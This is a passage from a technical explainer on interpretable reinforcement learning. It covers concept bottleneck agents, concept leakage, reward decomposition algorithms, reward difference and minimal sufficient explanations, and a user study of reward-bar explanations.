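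They also prove that the policy loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ)² in value compared with the best possible policy. With γ = 0.9 and an error ε of 0.1, the bound is 20, almost five times the robot's Q-value for charging, so it is more useful for comparing sets of concepts than for predicting performance. Raman and colleagues report that the algorithm recovers sets that experts had chosen by hand, and performs as well or better. It would probably not have prevented the Pong shortcut, though, because the opponent's height separates the states almost as well as the ball's height does, and nothing in the algorithm favors the ball.

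### Prism and concepts without names

In *Prism*, Pravetz (2026) trained an agent to play Go on a 7 × 7 board and collected its encoder's output for many positions. He used K-means, a clustering algorithm, to sort these outputs into 64 groups, numbered C0 to C63, without labels or a list of candidates. He then trained a new policy whose only input is the number of the current position's group.

To test whether the groups affect play, Pravetz took 500 positions and replaced the assigned group in each with five others in turn, for a total of 2,500 interventions. The chosen move changed in 69.4% of them. The policy has no other input, so the design already guarantees that the concepts cause the agent's decisions, though Pravetz presents this result as proof of it. The 69.4% measures how often different groups lead to different moves. The rate varied widely between positions, with a median of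 80%, and Pravetz suggests that some boards leave so few legal moves that the group hardly matters.

A second experiment measured how much each group contributes to winning. Whenever a position belonged to the group being tested, the agent played a random legal move instead of the one it would have chosen. Without these random moves, the agent won every game against GnuGo, an open-source Go program.

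| Group | Share of positions | Drop in percentage points | Win rate with random moves there |
|---|---|---|---|
| C47 | 33.0% | 9.4 | 90.6% |
| C16 | 15.4% | 48.2 | 51.8% |
| C29 | 6.3% | 9.4 | 90.6% |
| C6 | 4.6% | 7.2 | 92.8% |

The most frequent group, C47, therefore mattered much less than C16, which covered fewer than half as many positions. Ranking concepts by how often the agent used them would not have put the most important one first.

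Pravetz does not describe the positions in C16, and mentions adding verbal descriptions only as a possible extension. The clusters also changed when he repeated the clustering from different random starting points. Agreement between runs was 0.21 on the adjusted Rand index, where 1 means identical groups and 0 means chance. A more lenient measure gave 0.59, which suggests that some of the underlying structure recurs. To name C16, a Go player would have to study its positions and find something they share, and there may be no simple answer.

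The win rates are also weak evidence of skill at Go. Another of Pravetz's experiments accidentally produced a policy that gave the same output for every board position, and it beat GnuGo in 97.2% of games. C16 could contain positions that require judgement, or just positions where a random move disrupts a fixed routine that GnuGo can't handle.

### Concept leakage

The value of a named concept can also carry information that its name doesn't describe, which is called concept leakage. Suppose the robot's predictor outputs "battery low = 0.90" when the charger's light is green and 0.92 when it is red. Both values correctly indicate a low battery, and their concept losses are close, at 0.105 and 0.083. But *f* can use the difference to choose actions based on the colour of the light, and the joint loss encourages this if it earns more reward. An engineer would not notice on a screen that rounds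 both values to 0.9.

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that standard training ensures each unit can predict its concept, but not that the unit contains nothing else. The extra information undermines both reading the units and intervening on them. An engineer who changes the battery unit from 0.90 to 0.10 intends to change only the battery, but also erases the information about the light encoded in the same value.

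Some designs widen the channel on purpose. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Local Views*, train teams of agents with concepts that nobody labels. Each concept has a vector for "present", c⁺, and another for "absent", c⁻, and the agent blends them according to the probability *p* that the concept is present:

c = p c⁺ + (1 − p) c⁻

Both vectors depend on what the agent has seen and done, so even when *p* is 1, the blend can contain much more than the concept's presence. A second network has to reconstruct the agent's observation from these vectors, which ties them to what the agent sees but also favors vectors that hold extra detail.

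One remedy is to make concepts hard, so that *f* receives only the most likely category. "Battery low = 0.90" and "battery low = 0.92" both become "yes", so *f* can no longer infer the colour of the light from the difference. Ye and colleagues do this for all their tasks with categories. They also train *g* only on labels and freeze it before *f* learns, so training on the reward can't add extra information to the concepts. However, hard concepts also remove real differences of degree, so *f* can't distinguish a battery at 29% from one at 5%.

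Hard concepts with many categories can still carry hidden information. In Pong, where a single concept can have up to 704 values, the policy of Ye and colleagues earned 99% of the reward with 1,000 labels, although 65% of its concept values were wrong. Many of these may be near misses, since Ye and colleagues counted even a one-pixel error in Pong as wrong. *f* may also have learned to use the predictor's regular mistakes. Either way, the agent played well while showing people mostly incorrect values. With 5,000 labels, the error rate fell to 24% and the reward hardly changed, so the extra labels mainly improved readability.

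Another remedy penalises information directly, much as the β-VAE does. Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, add a penalty on I(X; C), the information that the concepts contain about the input, while preserving their information about the correct answer. They report better predictions and more reliable interventions across six families of models and three benchmarks. Almudévar and colleagues penalise each unit separately, so that it keeps only the information relevant to its own concept. This fits the problem more closely, because a limit on the total doesn't determine which unit holds which information. Both methods come from supervised learning, where a model predicts a known answer, and their effect on agents that learn from reward is less clear.

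SCoBots avoid this kind of leakage because they compute relations with fixed formulas, so the value labeled as the distance between two paddles contains only that distance. The Pong agent still obtained the ball's position from the opponent's paddle, which moved with the ball. Units that matched their labels more closely would not have prevented this, because the correlation was in the game itself.

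### What a bottleneck costs in reward

Galliamov and colleagues note that concept bottlenecks often reduce accuracy in supervised learning. The evidence in reinforcement learning is mixed, partly because researchers compare their agents with different baselines.

Delfosse and colleagues trained SCoBots and ordinary pixel-based agents on nine Atari games. The guided SCoBots in the last column used only the objects and relations the researchers considered useful, and received extra rewards in some games.

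| Game | Pixel-based agent | SCoBot | Guided SCoBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 2,127 | 5,080 | 5,043 |
| Bowling | 102 | 107 | 137 |
| Boxing | 90 | 97 | 69 |
| Freeway | 33.6 | 32.8 | 32.9 |
| Kangaroo | 790 | 2,777 | 4,050 |
| Pong | 16.4 | 17.2 | 17.5 |
| Seaquest | 837 | 1,055 | 2,411 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −23,004 | −6,530 |
| Tennis | −0.9 | 2.4 | 0.0 |

The unguided SCoBots did at least as well as the pixel-based agents in every game except Freeway, where they were slightly behind. However, they received almost perfect object data from the game's memory, while the pixel-based agents had to learn to interpret images. The researchers also tested networks that act on the same objects and relations with noisy data, in which 5% of detections failed and positions were off by a few pixels. Performance dropped noticeably only in Kangaroo. In Boxing, the guided agent couldn't tell how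 the boxers were moving because its list of concepts left out previous positions, speed and velocity, which may explain its poor result.

Without explicit relations, the decision trees performed worse in six of the nine games, whereas the neural networks did worse only in Seaquest, because a network can work out a distance from two positions and a tree can't easily do so. Designers who want a readable last step therefore have to choose the right relations in advance. Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge that lists of objects are not enough for a game like Ms. Pac-Man, where the agent must also understand a maze.

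Ye and colleagues report LICORICE's near-perfect scores as percentages of a baseline, the score that PPO reaches when given the true concepts. The percentages therefore measure how much is lost by predicting the concepts, but not how much is lost by ignoring the rest of the image. Ignoring the rest loses nothing in PixelCartPole and Pong, because the baseline is already the highest score the game allows. In the other three tasks, a pixel-based agent could in principle outscore the baseline.

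Prism provides the clearest comparison, because the agents with and without the bottleneck share an encoder. On Go, the bottleneck did no measurable harm. The agent with it won 99.1% of games and the original agent won 98.5%, although the weak opponent makes this less impressive. On the Atari game Breakout, the same method reduced the reward per life from 15.1 to 0.3, which is what a random agent earns. Pravetz attributes this drop to K-means grouping frames that looked alike but required opposite moves, since the right move depends on the ball's speed and direction. A bottleneck does little harm if its concepts include what the task depends on, but can otherwise reduce an agent to random play.

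### The robot's low-battery concept

At the junction, an engineer changes "battery low" from 0.9 to 0.1 and leaves the other two concepts alone. If the Q-values become 2.9 for charging and 4.4 for delivering, the robot delivers, and the engineer knows that the battery concept decided the choice. If they stay at 4.2 and 2.6, the robot still charges. This test shows whether the policy used the battery level, whereas a battery coordinate in a learned state shows only that the level was available to the policy.

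Ye and colleagues ran the same kind of test in DoorKey, where correcting the single concept "door open" corrected the agent's move. In a larger simulation, they corrupted the concepts at random, and the reward recovered as they restored them one at a time, starting with the most useful. Correcting concepts while the agent is operating is harder because someone has to know the true values. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) cites a method for supervised models that chooses which concepts to correct. That method needed 12 corrections on average to halve the error, compared with 43 when the concepts were chosen at random. Even 12 corrections would take a person too long if a robot makes several decisions a second.

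The engineer should also try small changes. If moving "battery low" from 0.90 to 0.92 makes the robot deliver, the number probably encodes information about something besides the battery. Large changes can create combinations that never occurred in training, and the response of *f* to those may be a poor guide to its normal behaviour.

If the robot still charges when its "battery low" concept is at 0.1, the charger may be only a short detour away, or the reward for docking may be too large. The concepts don't show which reason applies because they describe only the robot's situation, not what it gains by charging.

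## Learning a separate value for each type of reward

Engineers usually write a reward function as a sum of components. The delivery robot might gain points for handing over a parcel and for docking at the charger, and lose points for using energy and for running out of charge. Ordinary training software passes only the total to the learning algorithm at each step. With reward decomposition, the agent learns a separate Q-value for each component and takes the action whose Q-values have the highest sum.

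At the junction, the robot's values might look like this:

| Reward component | Charge | Deliver |
|---|---|---|
| Parcel delivered | 5.4 | 6.0 |
| Battery runs flat | −0.6 | −2.9 |
| Energy used | −1.1 | −0.6 |
| Docking bonus | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Total | 4.2 | 2.6 |

The four numbers listed above each total form a decomposed Q-value. The totals are the same 4.2 and 2.6 as before, but an engineer can now see that docking contributes only 0.5 to the value of charging. The parcel component of charging is 5.4 because it includes the expected reward for delivering the parcel once the robot has charged.

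Each number therefore depends on what the robot will do later, and the rows are consistent with each other only if they all refer to the same later behaviour. Not every algorithm ensures this. Earlier researchers had split rewards mainly to speed up learning. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019) split them to explain an agent's choices, and found that some of the earlier methods produced components that did not describe the agent at all.

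### Why the components add up

In a decomposed problem, the agent receives a list of rewards at each step, one number r_c for each type *c*. The component Q-value has the same definition as an ordinary Q-value, except that it counts only one type:

Q_c(s, a) = E[ r_c,₀ + γr_c,₁ + γ²r_c,₂ + … ]

In the maze from the first section, going right earned a reward of 2 on the third step, worth 1.62 at γ = 0.9. If each step also gives a reward of −0.1 for energy use, the energy component for going right is −0.1 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81) = −0.271, and the total is 1.62 − 0.271 = 1.349. Adding the two rewards at each step first gives −0.1, −0.1 and 1.9, and their discounted sum is also 1.349.

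The same holds when chance plays a part, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages:

Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

This step requires every component to average over the same possible futures with the same probabilities, so all the components must refer to the same policy. If the parcel row described a robot that heads for the customer and the battery row described one that never leaves the charger, their sum would not be the value of any single policy.

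*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) also gives each component a weight, so that the total is Σ w_c Q_c. An engineer can change a weight and recalculate the totals without retraining. Setting the docking weight to 0 gives 3.7 for charging and 2.5 for delivering. These are the values of the robot's present behaviour under a different reward. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that they don't predict what the robot would do after retraining with the new weights.

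### One update rule, three choices of next action

Juozapaitis and colleagues compare three algorithms that apply the Q-learning update to each component separately:

Q_c(s, a) ← Q_c(s, a) + α [ r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a′) − Q_c(s, a) ]

The algorithms differ only in a′, the next action whose value enters the update.

| Algorithm | Next action a′ | Behaviour that the components describe |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA) | The action with the highest Q_c(s′, a), chosen separately for each component | A different policy for each component, the best one for that type alone |
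| Decomposed SARSA (drSARSA) | The action the agent really takes next | The agent's policy during training, including its random exploration |
| Decomposed reward Q-learning (drQ) | The action with the highest Σ_c Q_c(s′, a), the same for all components | The policy of always taking the action with the highest total |

A room with two exits shows how much this matters. Exit A gives 10 points of type A, exit B gives 10 points of type B, and either one ends the episode. The agent can also wait, which gives no points and keeps it in the room. The discount factor is 0.99.

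Under HRA, the type A component of waiting is 0.99 × 10 = 9.9, since the best next action for type A is to take exit A. The type B component is also 9.9, since the best next action for type B is to take exit B. Waiting therefore totals 19.8, even though the agent can't take both exits, and each exit totals 10. These values are the same at every step, so the agent always waits and never earns a point.

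Under drQ, both components must use the same next action. If ties go to exit A, waiting is worth 9.9 of type A and nothing of type B. The total of 9.9 is less than 10, so the agent leaves at once.

The value drSARSA learns for waiting depends on how the agent explores. In the table below, the agent takes a random action one time in ten during training and otherwise takes exit A.

| Value of waiting | Type A | Type B | Total |
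|---|---|---|---|
| HRA | 9.90 | 9.90 | 19.80 |
| drSARSA | 9.56 | 0.34 | 9.90 |
| drQ | 9.90 | 0 | 9.90 |

The drSARSA agent also leaves, but its components include 0.34 of type B because it sometimes took exit B at random during training. Designers normally switch off this random exploration after training. The agent then always takes exit A, so the 0.34 reflects exit B, which the agent no longer takes.

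The error can be more serious near a hazard. If a robot learns to drive past a staircase while making random moves in training, its value components will include a large penalty for falling, even if the finished robot drives straight. Exploring less would shrink the error, but Juozapaitis and colleagues argue that an explanation also needs accurate values for the actions the agent rejects, which the agent can learn only by trying them. drQ avoids this conflict because its update is based on the policy without exploration, however much the agent explores.

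### Where the three rules came from

Reward decomposition began as a way to build complex agents from simple parts. In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Russell and Zimdars (2003) gave each of several subagents its own reward function. A central arbitrator adds the subagents' Q-values for each action and picks the action with the highest total. Russell and Zimdars showed that the resulting policy is globally optimal if the subagents learn with SARSA, but not if each runs Q-learning on its own reward.

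van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, chose separate Q-learning anyway, because it can make the values much easier to learn. If an agent has to collect five pieces of fruit, the best route depends on the positions of all five. The value of fetching a single piece depends only on where that piece and the agent are. They acknowledge that the summed values are "generally not consistent", which means that an agent that acts on them may miss the optimal policy.

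HRA became known for scoring 25,304 points in the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man from the standard start, compared with 15,693 for a human player and 6,673 for the best earlier algorithm. It was also given the positions of the objects on the screen, among other help. For this game, van Seijen and colleagues used a different version of HRA from the one whose update rule is in the table. In this version, every component describes an agent that moves at random. It also did best in their fruit-collecting task.

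The components then add up exactly because they all refer to the same random policy, but the agent follows a different one, so they can misdescribe its behavior. A player moving at random near a ghost is likely to bump into it, so the estimated ghost penalties are too large for an agent that steers away. When only a few pellets were left, these penalties outweighed the value of the pellets, and the agent had trouble finishing the level until the researchers rescaled the values.

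In *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) worked out when separate Q-learning leaves an agent stuck. If two exits give rewards r₁ and r₂, waiting appears to be worth γ(r₁ + r₂), and the agent stays whenever this exceeds both rewards. With equal rewards, this happens for any discount factor γ above 0.5. They call such a state an attractor and found one in Pac-Boy, a maze with fruit and two ghosts. With γ = 0.9, the agent went to the middle of the maze and stood still until a ghost came close.

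With γ = 0.4, the same method played almost perfectly. But a discount factor this low makes distant fruit nearly worthless, and small random errors in the reward were enough to hide what value remained. An agent whose components all used the overall best next action, as in drQ, played almost as well with γ = 0.9 and coped better with the errors.

This shared next action also comes from research on teams. In *Collaborative Multiagent Reinforcement Learning by Payoff Propagation* (Kok and Vlassis, 2006), each agent in a team updates its share of the value using the next action that is best for the whole team. drQ uses the same update with reward types in place of agents.

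### The convergence theorem and the deep version

Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that when drQ stores its values in a table, each component converges with probability 1 to its true value under the optimal policy. This holds under the usual conditions for Q-learning, which are that the agent keeps trying every action in every state and that the learning rates shrink, but not too fast (Σα = ∞ and Σα² < ∞).

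The sum of drQ's components follows the ordinary Q-learning rule, so older convergence proofs already cover the total. Laroche and colleagues had also shown that a shared next action leads to the optimal policy if every component has access to the full state. Convergence is harder to prove for the individual components. Standard proofs rely on updates that steadily shrink the error, but in drQ a tiny change in two nearly equal totals can switch the best next action and make a component's target jump. Juozapaitis and colleagues show that these jumps stop after a finite number of updates. This is plausible, because once the totals are accurate enough, the ranking of the actions stops changing and each component only has to evaluate a fixed policy.

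When the two exits in the room are exactly tied, the 9.9 for waiting belongs to type A if the agent favours exit A and to type B if it favours exit B. Both policies are optimal, so the reward function alone doesn't determine how the total divides between the two types.

For problems too large for a table, Juozapaitis and colleagues adapt the Deep Q-Network. Their version, drDQN, has a network for each component, and these networks may share their first layers. Each one learns as in an ordinary DQN, but with its own target:

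y_c = r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a⁺), where a⁺ = the action with the highest Σ_c Q_c(s′, a)

If the episode ends at s′, the target is just r_c. The theorem does not extend to neural networks, so accuracy has to be tested experimentally.

Other researchers have used the same structure. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) describes RD², a method whose loss differs from HRA's only in using the shared next action. *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Extended Reality Codec Adaptation* (Iturria-Rivera, Gaigalas and colleagues, 2024) splits a team's value both by agent and by reward type. Its agents adjust video streams for virtual and augmented reality in a simulated wireless network. According to the decomposition, the reward for delivered data packets contributed most to good performance.

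### Checking the components in Cliffworld

Cliffworld is a small grid with cliffs, a monster, gold bars and two treasure chests. The agent receives a reward of 10 for gold, 1 for one chest, 15 for the other, and −10 for a cliff. The episode ends when the agent reaches a cliff, the monster or a chest. Juozapaitis and colleagues trained agents with drDQN and with neural-network versions of drSARSA and HRA. Each agent learned separate values for cliffs, gold, monsters and treasure.

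The grid is small enough that the researchers could calculate exact component values. At intervals during training, they did this for the policy each agent would follow without exploration, then measured how far the agent's learned values were from the exact ones. The average error fell almost to zero for drDQN and drSARSA, and both agents found the best route. HRA's error remained large, and it did not learn the task.

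The components showed why the HRA agent got stuck in the cell directly below a treasure chest. It should have moved up, but it moved right into a wall, stayed where it was and repeated this until the episode ended. Its treasure component was about the same for every action, because a wasted step reduces the treasure's value by only 1% at a discount factor of 0.99. Its gold component was higher for the three actions that did not end the episode. The gold component is the value of going back for the gold among the cliffs, while the treasure component is the value of opening the chest next. As with the two exits, the agent kept delaying because that kept both rewards in prospect, and its explanation included gold that it never collected.

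The experiment is good evidence against HRA as a source of explanations, but weaker evidence for drDQN and drSARSA. Each network was linear and had a separate input for every cell, so it worked much like a table, and small errors in this setting don't guarantee small errors in a deep network that takes images as input. drSARSA's components were about as accurate as drDQN's, so the experiment doesn't demonstrate the problem with SARSA. That objection is based on theory, and its strength depends on how dangerous a random move is in the task.

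### Splitting the critic

Like DQN, drDQN only works with discrete actions. MacGlashan and colleagues describe a general way to decompose the value in actor-critic methods, which can also set a continuous quantity such as speed. The critic has one output per reward component, and each output learns from its own reward with the algorithm's usual update. The actor then trains on the weighted sum of these outputs, as it would on an ordinary Q-value.

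SAC-D is a version of soft actor-critic (SAC) that learns a separate value for each component of the reward. SAC adds a bonus for keeping actions varied, which SAC-D treats as one more component. SAC also trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates, because the actor tends to favor actions whose values are overestimated. Suppose one critic estimates two components at 5 and −1, for a total of 4, and the other estimates them at 3 and 2, for a total of 5. Taking the lower value of each component would give 3 and −1, and their total of 2 would be lower than either critic's estimate. SAC-D instead takes both components from the critic with the lower total, here 5 and −1.

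A second change, a method called CAGrad, deals with conflicts between components. The components' outputs share a network, so an adjustment that improves one can make another worse. CAGrad chooses each adjustment so that the component that benefits least still improves as much as possible. On eight simulated control tasks, a simple version of SAC-D without either change did significantly worse than SAC. With both changes, SAC-D did slightly better than SAC overall, though its scores varied more.

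*SLAC* (2025), a method for training real robots, also gives the critic a separate output for each reward term. Each output receives only the parts of the action that can affect its term. The aim is faster learning, and readable values are a by-product.

Component values explain a drDQN agent's actions more directly than a SAC-D agent's. A drDQN agent chooses the action with the highest sum of component values. In SAC-D, the components belong to the critic, and a separate actor network chooses the action from the state without using these values. Training pushes the actor towards actions that the critic rates highly, but the actor can lag behind. If the critic's total is highest at a speed of 0.6 metres per second and the actor drives the robot at 0.8, the components show why 0.6 would be a good speed, but not why the robot drives at 0.8. An engineer should check that the actor and critic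 roughly agree before reading the components as reasons for the action. MacGlashan and colleagues note that the link between components and actions is weaker still in methods that train the policy on the rewards it collected instead of on a learned Q-function.

### How much each component influences an action

A large component can have no effect on an action. If the robot will dock at the end of its trip whatever its speed, the docking bonus adds the same amount at every speed and gives it no reason to prefer one. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore measure influence, which is ideally how far the best action would move if the designers removed a component and retrained the agent. Since retraining for every component would be slow, they use an approximation based on slopes:

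I_c = λ ‖ ∇ₐQ(s, a) − ∇ₐQ₋c(s, a) ‖

Here ∇ₐQ is the direction in which changing the action raises the total fastest, Q₋c is the total without component *c*, and λ is a step size. Because the total is a weighted sum, ∇ₐQ − ∇ₐQ₋c is the slope of component *c* multiplied by its weight. Suppose driving slightly faster raises the parcel component at a rate of 3, lowers the energy component at a rate of 1 and leaves the docking component unchanged. With equal weights, parcels have 75% of the influence, energy has 25% and docking has none.

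The gap between critic and actor also limits this measure, because it describes how the critic would adjust the actor, not how the actor chose its action. The measure is also local, so it assigns no influence to a component that is flat around the current speed, even if that component contains a steep penalty for going much faster.

MacGlashan and colleagues tried this approach on a simulated two-legged robot that has to walk over obstacles. The main reward components were a reward for moving forward and a penalty for falling. In one run of a trained agent, the forward component had more influence except when the robot was about to fall into a pit and when it could not get past an obstacle. In the second case, it stood still, apparently because standing was better than falling.

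Early in training, the penalty for falling had the most influence, and many agents hardly moved. The researchers suspected that the penalty was discouraging the agents from exploring. To test this, they started the penalty at 1% of its normal weight and gradually raised it to full weight. Over ten trials, these agents made significantly more forward progress early in training than agents with a constant penalty.

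## Explaining a choice by comparing reward components

A decomposed Q-value lists what the agent expects from one action for each reward component. To see why the robot charged instead of delivering, an engineer has to compare the lists for the two actions. Juozapaitis and colleagues explain the choice by giving the full list of differences and a short selection of those that are enough to decide it.

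### Reward difference explanations

Suppose the engineers give the delivery robot a different reward function, with five components and no docking bonus. The robot earns points for delivering a parcel. It loses points for running out of charge on the way (stranding), draining the battery so deeply that it ages (battery wear), arriving late and using energy. At the junction, the totals are still 4.2 and 2.6.

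| Reward component | Charge | Deliver | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 7.0 | 9.0 | −2.0 |
| Stranding | −0.4 | −3.0 | +2.6 |
| Battery wear | −0.5 | −2.0 | +1.5 |
| Lateness | −1.0 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Energy | −0.9 | −1.2 | +0.3 |
| Total | 4.2 | 2.6 | +1.6 |

The last column is the reward difference explanation, or RDX. For two actions a₁ and a₂ in state *s*, it contains one difference for each component *c*:

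Δ_c(s, a₁, a₂) = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

Each difference is a reason for charging if it is positive and against charging if it is negative. Charging lowers the robot's expected delivery reward by 2.0 and adds 0.8 to its expected lateness penalty, but it reduces the expected penalties for stranding by 2.6, battery wear by 1.5 and energy by 0.3. The differences add up to 1.6, which is the robot's whole preference for charging. If the robot expects the same amount of a reward from both actions, the difference is 0.

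An RDX always compares two actions. If the robot could also wait at the junction, the engineer would need a second RDX to see why it charged instead of waiting, and the main reasons might be different.

*Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an RDX for a trained agent that plays an Atari game with two reward components, "gopher" and "ground". The agent's values for moving left are 0.882 for gopher and 0.683 for ground. Its values for moving left while firing are 0.486 for gopher and 0.73 for ground. Subtracting the second pair from the first gives +0.396 for gopher and −0.047 for ground. The agent therefore prefers to move left without firing, by 0.349, entirely because of the gopher component.

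### Minimal sufficient explanations

Two differences are easy to read, but Juozapaitis and colleagues mention a reward function for the video game Dota 2 with more than ten types of reward. For such cases they propose the minimal sufficient explanation (MSX), which keeps only enough components to show why one action beats the other. The MSX has a positive part and a negative part.

The calculation starts with the disadvantage *d*, the total size of all the reasons against the chosen action:

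d = Σ |Δ_c| over all components with Δ_c < 0

For the robot, *d* is 2.0 + 0.8 = 2.8. The positive half, MSX⁺, is the smallest set of components whose differences outweigh this:

MSX⁺ = the smallest set M for which Σ_{c in M} Δ_c > d

A program can find this set by adding the positive differences from largest to smallest until the sum exceeds *d*. Stranding alone gives 2.6, which is too little. Stranding and battery wear together give 4.1, which is enough. Stranding and energy would also be enough, at 2.9, but when several sets have the same size, the rule is to use the one with the largest sum.

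The negative half, MSX⁻, shows why a smaller positive set would not have been enough. It uses the just-insufficient advantage *v*, which is the sum of MSX⁺ without its smallest member:

v = Σ_{c in MSX⁺} Δ_c − min_{c in MSX⁺} Δ_c

MSX⁻ = the smallest set M for which Σ_{c in M} (−Δ_c) > v

For the robot, *v* is 4.1 − 1.5 = 2.6. The loss of delivery reward is only 2.0, so MSX⁻ must also include lateness, which brings the total to 2.8. The robot charges because this lowers the risk of stranding and the wear on the battery, which together outweigh a smaller delivery reward and a later arrival. The explanation leaves out energy.

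Stranding and battery wear are both necessary in MSX⁺, but only stranding is necessary for the robot to choose charging. If the engineer removes battery wear from the set, stranding alone no longer outweighs the disadvantage. But if battery wear were removed from the robot's values altogether, charging would still lead by 0.1, because the energy difference, which is not in the MSX, would make up the gap. If stranding were removed instead, delivering would lead by 1.0.

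The MSX also depends on how finely the designers divide the reward. If they had combined stranding and wear into a single "battery" component, its difference of +4.1 would outweigh the total disadvantage on its own. The just-insufficient advantage would then be 0, and the loss of delivery reward alone would exceed it. The explanation would include only battery and delivery, omitting lateness, even though the robot's preference had not changed.

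The MSX shortens some explanations more than others, keeping four of the robot's five components and both of the Atari agent's two. Juozapaitis and colleagues leave both halves empty when the agent expects the chosen action to be better on every component. In an earlier definition, Khan, Poupart and Black (2009) assumed the worst possible value for every reason left out, which made explanations longer. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead use the disadvantages that the agent predicts, since its preference comes from those. Iturria-Rivera and colleagues later adopted the RDX and the MSX for their video-streaming agents.

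### Finding faults in Lunar Lander

Juozapaitis and colleagues tried these explanations on Lunar Lander, a simulation in which an agent lands a spacecraft by firing its main, left or right engine, or none. The agent earns 100 points for a safe landing, loses 100 for a crash and loses points for using fuel. It also receives a shaping reward, extra reward that designers add to guide an agent towards the goal. The researchers split the total reward into eight components. Four came from the shaping reward and covered staying upright, touching the ground with the legs, being close to the landing pad and not moving too fast. The other four covered landing, crashing and two kinds of fuel.

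The drDQN agent learned to land safely, and the researchers expected it to choose actions near the landing pad mainly to avoid a crash. But the MSX for firing the main engine instead of doing nothing consisted mostly of two shaping components, speed and distance to the pad. The researchers report that this was generally true of its other decisions, though they give no count. The shaping reward did no obvious harm here, because slowing down near the pad also prevents crashes. But designers use shaping rewards as stand-ins for what they really want, and if the two conflicted, this agent would probably follow the shaping reward.

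The HRA agent, whose components each learn as if the others did not exist, crashed instead of landing. Shortly before one crash, its RDX showed that it preferred doing nothing to firing the main engine because doing nothing saved fuel and avoided penalties for speed and instability. A crash ends the episode, so the agent receives no further penalties.

The same agent had also learned large positive Q-values for some penalties, including the one for speed. These estimates had to be wrong, because a penalty is never above 0 and so its discounted sum can't be either. The researchers traced the error to Adam, the algorithm that adjusted the network's parameters. Adam's adaptive step sizes can push some estimates slightly above 0 early in training. These estimates are then used in the targets for other estimates, so the error can grow. An ordinary Q-value would probably have hidden the fault,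 because a total that includes a landing bonus can correctly be positive.

These examples show that examining reward components can reveal faults that are not visible in the totals. However, the people who found the faults had built the tool and knew what values to expect, so the examples don't show how easily others would find them.

### What newcomers learned from reward bars

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested whether reward components help people with no training in AI. They recruited 124 participants at Oregon State University, excluding computer science students and anyone who had taken an AI course. About half studied engineering, and 97 had at least ten hours' experience with strategy games, so they were not a typical sample of the public.

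The researchers built a simple strategy game in which the agent controls a tank surrounded by four objects and must attack one of them each turn. It gains points for damaging enemies and loses points for damage to itself or its allies. The agent's reward had six components, such as damage to enemy forts and damage to friendly forts. The interface could display these as 24 bars, six for each of the four possible attacks. It could also display saliency maps, which highlighted the objects that most affected the agent's values.

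One group saw reward bars, another saw saliency maps, a third saw both and a control group saw neither. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted which object the agent would attack, then saw its choice with their group's explanation. At the end, they described in their own words how the agent worked.

In *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, a longer journal version of the study, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020) explain how they turned these descriptions into a mental-model score. They gave 25% for each of four ideas: the agent acts consistently, maximises its score, attacks enemies rather than friends, and prefers large, healthy targets. They added small bonuses for further insights and deducted small amounts for mistakes.

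The table shows the main comparisons. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the explanation had no effect. The researchers treated values below .05 as significant.

| Higher-scoring participants | Compared with | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Saw bars and maps | Saw neither | .005 |
| Saw bars, with or without maps | Did not see bars | .0123 |
| Saw maps, with or without bars | Did not see maps | .0858 |

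Seeing bars helped overall, but only the group with both explanations scored significantly higher than the control group. The scoring may also have favoured people who saw bars. One of the four ideas was that the agent maximises its score, and the tutorial introduced the bars as the AI's prediction of its future score. Of the 46 people who mentioned this idea, 36 had seen bars. It is also hard to isolate the benefit of combining the two explanations, because the group with both saw more saliency maps than the group with maps alone.

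Eight people noticed a fault that Anderson and colleagues call paranoia. The agent expected large penalties for harming its allies even when it was about to attack an enemy. But after training, it seemed to attack allies only when it had no other target. The expected penalties came from random attacks during training, which SARSA includes in its value estimates.

All eight participants who mentioned the fault had seen the bars. Because about half of all participants saw bars, the probability of this happening by chance is about 1 in 250, although the researchers looked for 18 themes, which makes a chance result for at least one of them more likely. The fault was far from obvious even with bars, since roughly seven in eight of the people who saw them didn't mention it. One participant who noticed it guessed that the agent was afraid of reaching a map with only friendly forts. The guess was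 sensible, but the participant couldn't have learned from the bars that the cause lay in training.

People who saw bars also reported higher mental demand on a standard workload questionnaire than people who saw only saliency maps. The difference was about half a standard deviation (p = .007).

### Predicting the agent's next move

Participants who understood the agent better could not reliably predict what it would do. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Accuracy varied widely from one decision to the next, and no group improved with practice. The two groups with bars were the most accurate at only five of the 14 decisions, and the group with only saliency maps was also the most accurate at five. Anderson and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether the bars help people predict actions.

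The bars did seem to help in three decisions that involved an enemy tank. Many participants expected the agent to attack the tank because it was weak or because it threatened a friendly city, but the agent ignored tanks whenever there was another enemy. Both groups that saw bars predicted these decisions better than both groups that didn't. In the hardest of the three, 77% of participants were wrong, and about two-thirds of those who were right had seen bars. None of the six reward components was for damaging or destroying a tank, which may be why the agent ignored tanks and why seeing the bars helped participants predict this.

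In another decision, the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies. Everyone who had seen only the bars failed to predict this. The researchers suggest that the agent's choice depended on its own health, which the saliency maps showed but the bars did not.

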